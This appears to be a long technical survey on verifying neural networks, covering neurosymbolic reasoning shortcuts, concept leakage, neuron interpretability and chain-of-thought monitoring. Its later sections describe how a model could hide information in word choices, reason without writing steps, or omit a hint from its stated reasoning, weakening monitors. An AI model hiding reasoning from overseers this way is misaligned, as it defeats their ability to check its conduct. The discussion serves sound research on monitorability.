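Training might also produce systematic behaviour without special codes or slots. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used an ordinary transformer and changed its training data. Each training example is a small invented language. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep" means a blue disc. The model has to infer that "fep blicket" means three blue discs. After training on many such languages, it has to interpret new phrases in a new language without further training. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and concluded that only this one was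 both as systematic and as flexible as people.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best-performing version of the model on 100 random phrases from the grammar that Lake and Baroni used for evaluation. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to meanings. The model interpreted 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

One of the difficult phrases had the form "*x* surround *y* after *z* thrice", which means three discs of colour *z* followed by *x*, *y*, *x*. The model could interpret it when all three colours were the same but often failed when *x* was different. It also did much worse with some colours than with others. The model was right 62% of the time when the colour it had seen only by itself was green, compared with 16% when that colour was yellow. In a symbol system, a rule applies because of a phrase's form, so the colour a word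 stands for should make no difference.

The model also had trouble learning rules that produced a number of discs it had not practised. Lake and Baroni's training languages included only rules that produced two to eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model could learn to repeat a disc five times but not once or nine times. When they trained a new model without rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though it had practised with three and five.

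Supporters of neural networks can reply that people are not perfectly systematic either. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks and people should meet the same standard. People rely on shortcuts in tasks like this one, and they judge logical arguments less accurately when the conclusions conflict with what they know. Language models make similar mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas respond that nobody has tested people on the phrases the model got wrong, and they strongly doubt that anyone who could repeat a disc three or five times would fail at four.

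Griffiths and colleagues are more optimistic about large models, which can write a Shakespearean proof that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to occur in their training data. They also cite a finding that about 67% of sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had grammatical structures found in none of its training sentences. They acknowledge that small changes to a dangerous request, such as misspellings or unusual capitalization, can still lead a model to answer it unsafely.

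Comparing a network with people helps us judge whether it is a good model of the mind. Verification needs a stricter standard, because a network that fails on even one input violates its specification, no matter how many people would make the same mistake.

### What discreteness contributes

Most of these experiments cannot show whether discreteness helps, because both sides of each comparison are discrete. They do show that discreteness is not enough, because three discrete codes fell short: Kottur and colleagues' object-by-object code, Carmeli and colleagues' untaught codebook, and the programs that a network reads all at once.

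Macfarlane and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that discreteness can help codes become compositional. Averaged over their three tests, the full system was 97% accurate. Accuracy fell to 1% when they made the program continuous and to 5% when they made the intermediate lists continuous. But it also fell to 2% when they kept the discrete program and removed the step-by-step execution. This design therefore needed both discrete tokens and a separate step for each token. One plausible reason is that discreteness removes small errors between steps, so a token receives the same kind of input whether it comes first or eighth.

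The advantage held for only some kinds of new problem. On a harder set of list-processing programs, the Neural Language Interpreter did better than a system with continuous programs when it had to write longer programs or mix different kinds of operation. It did worse when operations came in an unfamiliar order or had to do something new.

Models may also develop discrete states without having them imposed. Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics*, object that a codebook assumes discreteness instead of explaining how it arises. In their model, a continuous state drifts until it settles near one of many stable points, each corresponding to a sequence of symbols. They report that it performs about as well as models that pick vectors from a codebook. But training still requires the model to output discrete symbols,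 so some of the pressure toward discreteness comes from the designers.

The designs that worked gave the network a place or a step for each part and a task that rewarded using the parts separately. Designers can supply both when they know what the parts should be, as Carmeli and colleagues did by grouping blue circles with blue squares. The Neural Language Interpreter found its own parts, but only for operations on short lists, where the researchers could easily confirm that token 231 meant a shift of one position.

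## Neurosymbolic systems whose symbols mean the wrong thing

Token 231 got its meaning during training, and researchers worked out that meaning afterwards. In a neurosymbolic system, people instead choose the symbols, and usually write the rules, before training begins. A neural network converts raw input, such as a camera image, into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A logical component then applies fixed rules to those symbols to derive an answer, such as "stop".

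Neurosymbolic systems should be the best case for formal checking. Their rules are already written down, so a verifier doesn't have to extract them from the network's weights. In DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, the rules also compute the answer, so the system cannot give one that contradicts them. Some other designs only penalize the network during training for breaking the rules, which guarantees less.

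The symbols still come from a network. Training data usually contain only the correct answers, because labelling every symbol in every image is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When "stop" is the correct answer, training increases this probability, which it can do by raising either of the other two. The correct answer doesn't show which of the two was in the picture.

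### Two inverted lamps

A case with two bits shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose each image shows two lamps, and the network outputs *c*₁ for the left lamp and *c*₂ for the right one, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The rule is *y* = *c*₁ XOR *c*₂, so *y* is 1 when exactly one lamp is on. The training data contain images and the correct *y*, but not the correct *c*₁ and *c*₂. A network that reports every lamp as its opposite gets every answer right:

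| Actual lamps | Symbols the network outputs | *y* from the rule | Correct *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier could check every step from the symbols to the answer and find no mistake, even though *c*₁ = 1 now means the left lamp is off. More data would not help, because the table already covers every case.

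Inversion is one of many wrong readings. Both lamps off and both lamps on give *y* = 0, so the network can report each of these cases as 0, 0 or as 1, 1, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The two cases with one lamp on also allow four. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 readings that get every answer right, 15 of which are wrong about the lamps.

The number falls if the same network processes each lamp separately. It then has four options: report the lamp correctly, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. Always giving the same output makes *y* = 0 every time, which is wrong in half the cases. That leaves the correct reading and the inverted one, which give the same answers.

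### Pedestrians and red lights

In the driving example, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop for both, so the mistake is harmless as long as the rules stay the same. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine moving this network to an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. When someone steps into the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so under its rules the ambulance drives on.

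A proof that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is active would be valid but would not protect the person in the road, as with the code that responded to painted stripes. Here, though, engineers chose the name in advance and built the rules around it, which makes the mistake easier to overlook. Marconato and colleagues note that people expect names and meanings to match because they do in ordinary logic programming.

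Drew McDermott warned about such names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He argued that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something, and suggested calling it G0034 instead to see whether anyone was still convinced. If the ambulance's rule read "stop whenever G0034 is active", the proof would still be valid, but nobody would conclude from it that pedestrians are safe.

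Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks how symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on a reader. He compares a system of pure symbols to a Chinese dictionary used by someone who knows no Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. He proposed connecting basic symbols to the senses through networks that learn to sort perceptions into categories. Neurosymbolic systems are built much like this. The inverted lamps example shows that a connection to the senses is not enough. The symbol *c*₁ tracks the left lamp perfectly, but the rest of the system treats it as meaning the opposite, and so does everyone who reads the output.

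### Counting the readings that fit

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues defined a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of assigning symbols that fits the training answers as well as any other but does not match the true symbols. More training tends to reduce ordinary errors, but it does not correct a shortcut, because the shortcut is already an optimum of the training objective.

They also showed how to count shortcuts. Let *g* be the true combination of symbols in an image, α(*g*) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. If the image fully determines the true symbols, and the symbols fully determine the answer, the number of readings that fit is

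$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

One of these readings is correct and the rest are shortcuts. For the lamps, the formula gives 16 readings. With three lamps and a rule that checks whether an odd number are on, each answer fits four combinations, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 readings. The formula covers only networks that always report the same symbols for the same case. If two such readings fit, a network using probabilistic logic can usually mix them in any proportion.

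Four things determine the count:

- **The rules.** If every combination of symbols led to a different answer, only the correct reading would fit.
- **The data.** Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still come out right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first new sum fixes 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.
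- **The training objective.** Designers can also require the network to rebuild the image from its symbols, so that it can't report two different cases the same way. For the two lamps, this leaves four readings, but the inverted one is among them.
- **The network's design.** Reading each lamp separately cut the 16 readings to two.

### Labels and extra tasks

Defenders of neurosymbolic systems can reply that designers rarely have to rely on a single question. Suppose the lamp network must also determine whether both lamps are on, using the same two symbols. Inverted symbols would then produce a wrong answer when both lamps are on, because they would represent both as off. The two questions together leave four possible readings instead of 16, since the network can still mix up which lamp is lit when only one is. Labelling one image of each of the two cases with a single lit lamp would rule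 out the three wrong readings, if the network treats all images of the same case alike. Likewise, a network trained on the rules for both cars and ambulances could not confuse pedestrians with red lights if the data included enough emergencies.

Marconato and colleagues tested such remedies on DeepProbLog and two other systems, starting with tasks whose training data covered every combination of symbols. For each system, they trained networks until 30 fitted the data almost perfectly. All the networks trained on the three-bit version of XOR learned shortcuts, as did between 83% and 100% of those trained to add two handwritten digits. When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, none learned shortcuts. This remedy works on XOR with three bits because inverting all three changes whether an odd number are on. Inverting two bits doesn't change this, so networks could still have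 learned the inverted reading on a two-bit version.

Separate processing was not enough when the data lacked some combinations. In one test, the networks learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits, so they could swap the meanings of even and odd digits without getting any sum wrong. The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of reports that are correct with the share of true cases found. The "spread" remedy rewards the network for using all its symbols about equally often.

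| Task | Remedy | Score on answers | Score on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding even or odd digits | None | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Labels for some symbols | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | Spread | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| | Labels and spread | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| | Labels, spread and rebuilding the image | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| A few digit pairs | Addition only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Multiplication only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| | Addition and multiplication | 100.0 | 99.8 |
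| Driving scenes | None | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | Spread | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | Labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| | Labels and spread | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The digit results support the defence. A second task nearly eliminated the problem, and so did labels combined with other remedies, although the best combination depended on the system. One of the other two systems never scored above 61.5 on the symbols of even and odd digits. The driving results are much less encouraging. Even with labels, the network was poor at recognizing the 21 concepts in real street scenes, and the labels for left turns were often wrong. The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies tried on this driving benchmark, and none of them prevents every shortcut.

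An extra task can also help less than it seems to. A network trained to predict both sums and products can read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 and still get every answer right on the examples with 4 and 5 and with 3 and 2, since neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. These examples therefore allow more than the correct reading, contrary to what the introduction states. An example with two equal digits would expose the swap.

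Large pretrained models may be less likely to learn symbols with the wrong meaning, because they use the same internal concepts for many different tasks. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like concept labels and extra tasks, at least for simple concepts such as colour and shape. But they urge caution, because models that process images and text still misidentify some basic visual concepts. Language models that write symbolic programs to solve a task sometimes invent symbols with no sound connection to the input and still reach high accuracy.

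### When the rules fix the meanings

For some tasks, researchers can prove that the network will learn the intended meanings. A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, presented by Marconato and colleagues, shows that if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the data perfectly has the right symbols. Besides the assumptions behind the count, the theorem requires the logical component to become less confident when the network splits probability between symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this requirement.

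A result from 2023 also covers networks that make some mistakes. It applies when the same network reads each of *k* objects separately and the rule gives a different answer for each symbol repeated *k* times. Addition meets the second condition, because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2, but XOR gives 0 in both cases. The training data must also contain examples with repeated symbols. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 have no repeated digit, which is why the wrong reading could survive. Under these conditions, the error rate on symbols is at most proportional to the *k*th root of the error rate on answers. For two digits, cutting the error rate on answers a hundredfold therefore lowers the limit on symbol errors only tenfold.

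Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard it is to determine whether a set of rules fixes what a network's outputs mean. They consider one-to-one readings, in which no two outputs share a meaning. In one example, a network has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the rules, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Knowing that the first output means 0 leaves two, and also knowing that the second means 1 leaves only the correct one.

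Labels for two of the four outputs were enough here, but in the worst case a designer has to label every output whose meaning is in doubt. Meanings can also be ambiguous when no two of them can be swapped. If three outputs must each be one more than the previous one, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again, swapping any two values breaks the rule, but the outputs could still mean 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. Labeling any one of the three outputs determines the other two.

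Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether the symbols' intended meaning is the only possible one is coNP-complete, so deciding whether another meaning exists is NP-complete. Ruling out other meanings before training a network may therefore be as hard as ruling out bugs in a trained one. Their program, which uses a logic solver to search for other meanings, can still settle small cases.

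They also looked for symmetries, which are ways of renaming values that turn every valid reading into another valid one. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that their definition applies the same renaming to every symbol, which makes no sense if some symbols stand for colours and others for shapes. On a benchmark of rendered objects, the most direct workaround left 91% of pairs of readings unexplained. Giving each symbol its own renaming explained all of them.

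Xu then trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and recorded 94 cases in which wrong digits led to the right answer. In all of them the product was 0, the one answer the theory had singled out. Since 0 × 3 and 0 × 8 are both 0, misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the cases occurred with 7 instead. Random misreadings would also have clustered in the same places, but at about 6.2 per training run instead of the 9.4 observed, so training seems to have added to the problem.

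If the rules don't determine what the symbols mean, a system can at least report its uncertainty. For the lamps, it would ideally give the correct and the inverted reading equal probability. Many systems can't do this, because they treat the symbols as independent. If the left lamp is on and the right one is off, a network that gives each symbol a 50% chance of being 1 also gives the pair (1, 1) a 25% chance, although that pair leads to the wrong answer. A method called bears instead trains several networks and pushes them toward different readings. Symbols on which the networks disagree are suspect. Agreement is weaker evidence that a symbol has the right meaning, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

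### Concepts that carry extra information

Labelling every symbol may not solve the problem. Concept bottleneck models usually take this approach. People label named concepts in the training examples, a network learns to predict them, and a final component learns to derive the answer from the predictions. A concept can match its label every time and still carry information that its name doesn't mention, a problem known as *concept leakage*.

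Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. If it can detect signs of spread in its input, it may encode them in the exact value of "aggressive", for example by outputting 0.95 when the cancer has spread and 0.80 when it has not. A doctor would read both values as "yes" and have no way of knowing what the recommendation was based on.

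Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

$$\text{leakage of concept } i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the true concept, *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction, and *y* is the answer. *I* and *H* stand for shared and total information, as in the formula for positional disentanglement. A similar score measures how much extra information concepts carry about each other.

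Suppose *y* is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The true value of the first concept provides 38% of the information in *y*. Suppose the model's output for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is, and 0.1 when neither is. If values above 0.5 count as "present", the model always gets the first concept right. But this output alone determines *y*, so the leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

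Measuring accuracy can't reveal this. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on simple images, both with perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on concepts and answers. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a human overseer might to correct a mistake. One model was as accurate as a final component trained on the true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had relied on information that the true concepts don't contain. Putting more weight on concept labels during training reduced this leakage in such models but never eliminated it.

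A low leakage score isn't always reassuring either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the scores for four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A proof about those concepts therefore wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

### Whether on/off concepts stop the leak

If each concept must be strictly on or off, a model can't encode extra information in the difference between 0.80 and 0.95. This is the clearest benefit of discreteness in this area, and there is good evidence for it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on tasks with two possible answers and concepts that didn't help choose between them. Models with continuous concepts were still highly accurate, while those with on/off concepts were right about half the time, as they should be.

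*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test that shuffled the concept labels, making the concepts meaningless. A model that relies only on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. A model with on/off concepts stayed at or near chance, but one with continuous concepts was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

On/off values are only a partial solution. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random on/off concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about simple data such as handwritten digits. One of the datasets that Parisini and colleagues used describes birds from 200 species by 112 on/off attributes, and the task is to identify the species. Eight bits are enough to number 200 species, so a network that could control which attributes it got wrong could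 encode the species in its mistakes.

A separate restriction on training removes the incentive to encode extra clues about the answer in the concepts. In the on/off models for which Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage, the network that predicts the concepts never learns from the answers, and the final component trains on the true concepts. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for encoding such clues, and the final component never learns to use them. If the two parts train together, on/off values still limit how much information each concept can carry, but training rewards any information within that limit that helps predict the answer.

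A model with strict concepts lacks information it needs if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the cancer example, a model without leakage would have to recommend treatment without information about whether the cancer has spread. Designers can add the missing concept if they know what it is and have labels for it. Some instead let the final component read other features of the input directly, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes as a bypass around the bottleneck. This can restore accuracy, but a proof about the named concepts then covers only part of what determines the answer. The same choice would be much harder for a language model, because nobody can list all the concepts it needs to predict the next word.

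## Evidence from models in use: neurons, written reasoning and checked proofs

Nobody can list all the concepts a language model needs, but training may have given many of them their own unit. A verifier could then use these units somewhat like symbols, without anyone forcing a codebook on the model. Neurons are the obvious candidates. An engineer can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, but not the neurons, because each neuron transforms its own number separately from the rest.

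### Neurons with one main job

From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity an auditor counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. It has one job if only the strong responses count, and perhaps three if the weaker ones count too.

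According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one thing and extended to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who knows this history can make sense of the neuron, but a verifier would need a formula that covers all three cases and specifies how the neuron responds to "do it myself".

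Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions predict what neurons do in another Qwen model. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They don't conclude that every neuron has a single meaning, and they give the example of a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

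A neuron's effect on the model can be simpler than the list of things that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates in two seemingly unrelated contexts, when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it promotes the word "John" in both. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

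Despite these results, a large model still has many parts to follow. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

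### What a labelled neuron offers a verifier

The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds a multiple of the same vector for every possible input. This follows from the model's design, so establishing it requires no examples. But the condition that activates the neuron depends on all the layers below it, and the effect of its vector depends on the layers above. The evidence for both comes from samples.

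A description that is right 95% of the time is useful to someone looking for a fault, but a proof that relied on 20 such descriptions would be unreliable. If their errors were independent, all 20 would be right only 36% of the time. A verifier also cannot ignore the weak activations, because the 2.9% rise in error from discarding them is an average, and on a particular input they could decide the answer. To rule this out, a verifier would have to bound the combined effect of thousands of small contributions. Gross and colleagues found that such bounds can be very loose even in a one-layer transformer.

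The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description fitted to ordinary text may fail in those situations.

Labelled neurons have practical uses that require no proof. Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text, and the neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

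Reasoning with symbols also requires operations that depend on how the symbols are combined, Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition. Transformers can meet this condition. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky and colleagues designed a language for symbolic programs and a compiler that turns each program into a transformer that runs it exactly. Trained models may learn something similar for simple patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some attention heads that convert words into abstract variables, others that continue a pattern in those variables, and a third group that converts the result back into a word. Such heads could use "cat dog cat" and "red blue red" to complete "sun tree" with "sun". The evidence comes from interventions on examples, so it doesn't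 establish that the heads apply the rule to every word.

### Written reasoning as a discrete channel

Language models in everyday use already pass their reasoning through a discrete bottleneck. When a model writes out a chain of thought, it chooses one token at the end of each pass through its layers and starts the next pass from that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 16.6 bits, little more than a single code from the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues. The tokens are words that people can read, unlike those codes or the invented tokens that some models learn to reason in.

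A transformer can do some computations only by writing out intermediate results as tokens. Each attention layer reads only vectors produced by lower layers, so information that moves to a later position in the text also moves up the stack. From the top layer, it can return to the bottom only as a token. In a model with 96 layers, a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore run through at most 96 layers before the model has to output part of it as a token.

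A model can do a lot of computation in a single pass through 96 layers, though. If it can multiply 17 by 24 in one pass, it doesn't have to write down the intermediate products, and if it writes some anyway, the answer may not depend on them. As in the systems with invented tokens, the computation at later positions can also use the continuous vectors at earlier ones, so the words are not the only link between steps.

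The words that do appear may carry something other than their ordinary meaning. Suppose a model writes "so" when an intermediate result is even and "therefore" when it is odd. Readers would treat the two words as synonyms, but later steps could use the information. Twenty such choices could distinguish about a million cases. Restricting a model to tokens limits how much information it can pass on at each step, but doesn't determine what the tokens mean.

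### How much answers depend on the words

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) measures how far a model's answers depend on its written steps, using a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing down the contents of all four boxes after each swap. Xin then replaces one of the written states with a wrong one and lets the model continue.

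Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2. The correct state is B A C D, but Xin changes the text to C A B D. The next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the text now writes C A D B, while one that has tracked the boxes internally writes B A D C.

The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered text 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest (14 billion) followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Small models often failed because they tracked the boxes incorrectly, but the trend remained when Xin counted only problems in which the model's own steps had been correct before the edit. Models almost never returned to the true state.

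Without written steps, every model that was competent at the task did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, so the models depended on the written states for these problems. With two swaps, the share of correct answers without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Larger models were starting to solve short problems internally, and Xin expects them to rely less on the text for these.

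This helps explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. Xin cites a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. They used ordinary tasks, and a larger model may be able to do some of those without writing anything. Xin's result has limits. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, the models' special reasoning mode was off, and following an edit doesn't rule out other computation happening at the same time.

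Newer models can do more in a single pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied how well models reason without writing steps and how well they control what their written steps contain. Reasoning without written steps improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Control over written steps could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

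The link with perplexity matters because the first and longest stage of training is designed to lower it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lowering perplexity consistently makes models better at reasoning without words. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times. Looping lets a model take more steps before it has to produce a token.

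Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But other methods can reveal some of this internal reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies the concepts a model is poised to put into words, and it uncovered reasoning that never appeared in the output. However, these concepts are features of continuous vectors, so the technique doesn't give a checker a list of discrete steps.

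A model can also need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave something out of it. If the model had to make a recommendation based on the final arrangement of the boxes, it might need every written swap to work out that arrangement. It might then choose between two recommendations because of a hint in the question that it never mentions. Editing the swaps would change the answer but wouldn't reveal the hint.

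### Translating written steps into logic

For some purposes, the written steps don't have to match the model's computation. If the premises are true and every step follows from what came before, the conclusion is true, however the model arrived at it. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to check reasoning written in ordinary English. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child who lives with a parent qualifies". A solver then checks whether the step follows from what came before.

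In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, and a document states that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. One of the model's steps says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which becomes

$$\mathrm{age}(\text{Charlie}, 2023) \le 18$$

This doesn't follow from the year of birth alone, because the solver has no premise relating ages to years. The language model therefore proposes the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. Charlie is then under 21, so he qualifies under the rule in the document.

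If the step had been "at most 15", the solver would have found only that it doesn't follow from the premise, because an age of 10 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15". Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the solver would have found a contradiction. For that, it would need another premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age, which people supply without noticing when they read that he was born in 2005.

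The table shows the method's results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A chain passes only if every step passes. In the last column, the model had one chance to revise each chain that failed.

| Type of question | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall | Chains that passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 33.4% |
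| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 25.2% |

A chain that passes is more likely to have the right answer, but in biomedicine the difference is only three percentage points. Most failures occurred because the system could not find acceptable premises to support a step. Revision made these failures less common but hardly changed the rate of translation errors.

Some chains passed the check but gave wrong answers, which is more troubling for a verifier. True premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion, so unless the answer key is wrong, each of these chains must have a false premise or have been mistranslated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove only that the translated reasoning follows from the premises, not that the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

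*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) measures translation errors directly. Its system translates a language model's informal proofs about computer programs one step at a time. The developers inspected 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 (83%) correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, the system would translate every step of a ten-step proof correctly about one time in six.

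A translation can be wrong even when the formal language accepts it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an AI agent that translated mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% passed a model's check of whether they kept the original meaning. People who reviewed the rejected translations found that the checking model had turned down some faithful ones. These made up about a fifth of the gap, so the true figure was probably closer to 63%. Showing the agent Lean's error messages helped most, but nearly half of the extra translations that Lean then accepted failed the meaning check. Newer models seem to translate better. The same checking model rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, but the reviewers classified only four as translation errors.

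*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates how small such errors can be, using the calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints) attains its maximum. One plausible translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. A function on an empty set has no maximum, so the translated statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may discover the mistake.

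Reversing the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*" is more dangerous. The theorem is that there is a point *x* such that, for every point *y*, the value at *x* is at least as large as the value at *y*. In the reversed version, for every *y* there is an *x* whose value is at least as large, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the reversed version, and a careless reader might mistake that version for the theorem. In a pilot study with graduate-level analysis, 19% of translations changed the meaning in some way.

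Lean can expose some of these errors. *FaithformBench* (2026) treats each reasoning step as a claim that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and looks for a proof of the translated claim or of its opposite. If a step is known to be valid and Lean accepts a proof of the opposite, the translation must be wrong. But this check can't catch a translation that is true but means something different from the original step, like the reversed theorem.

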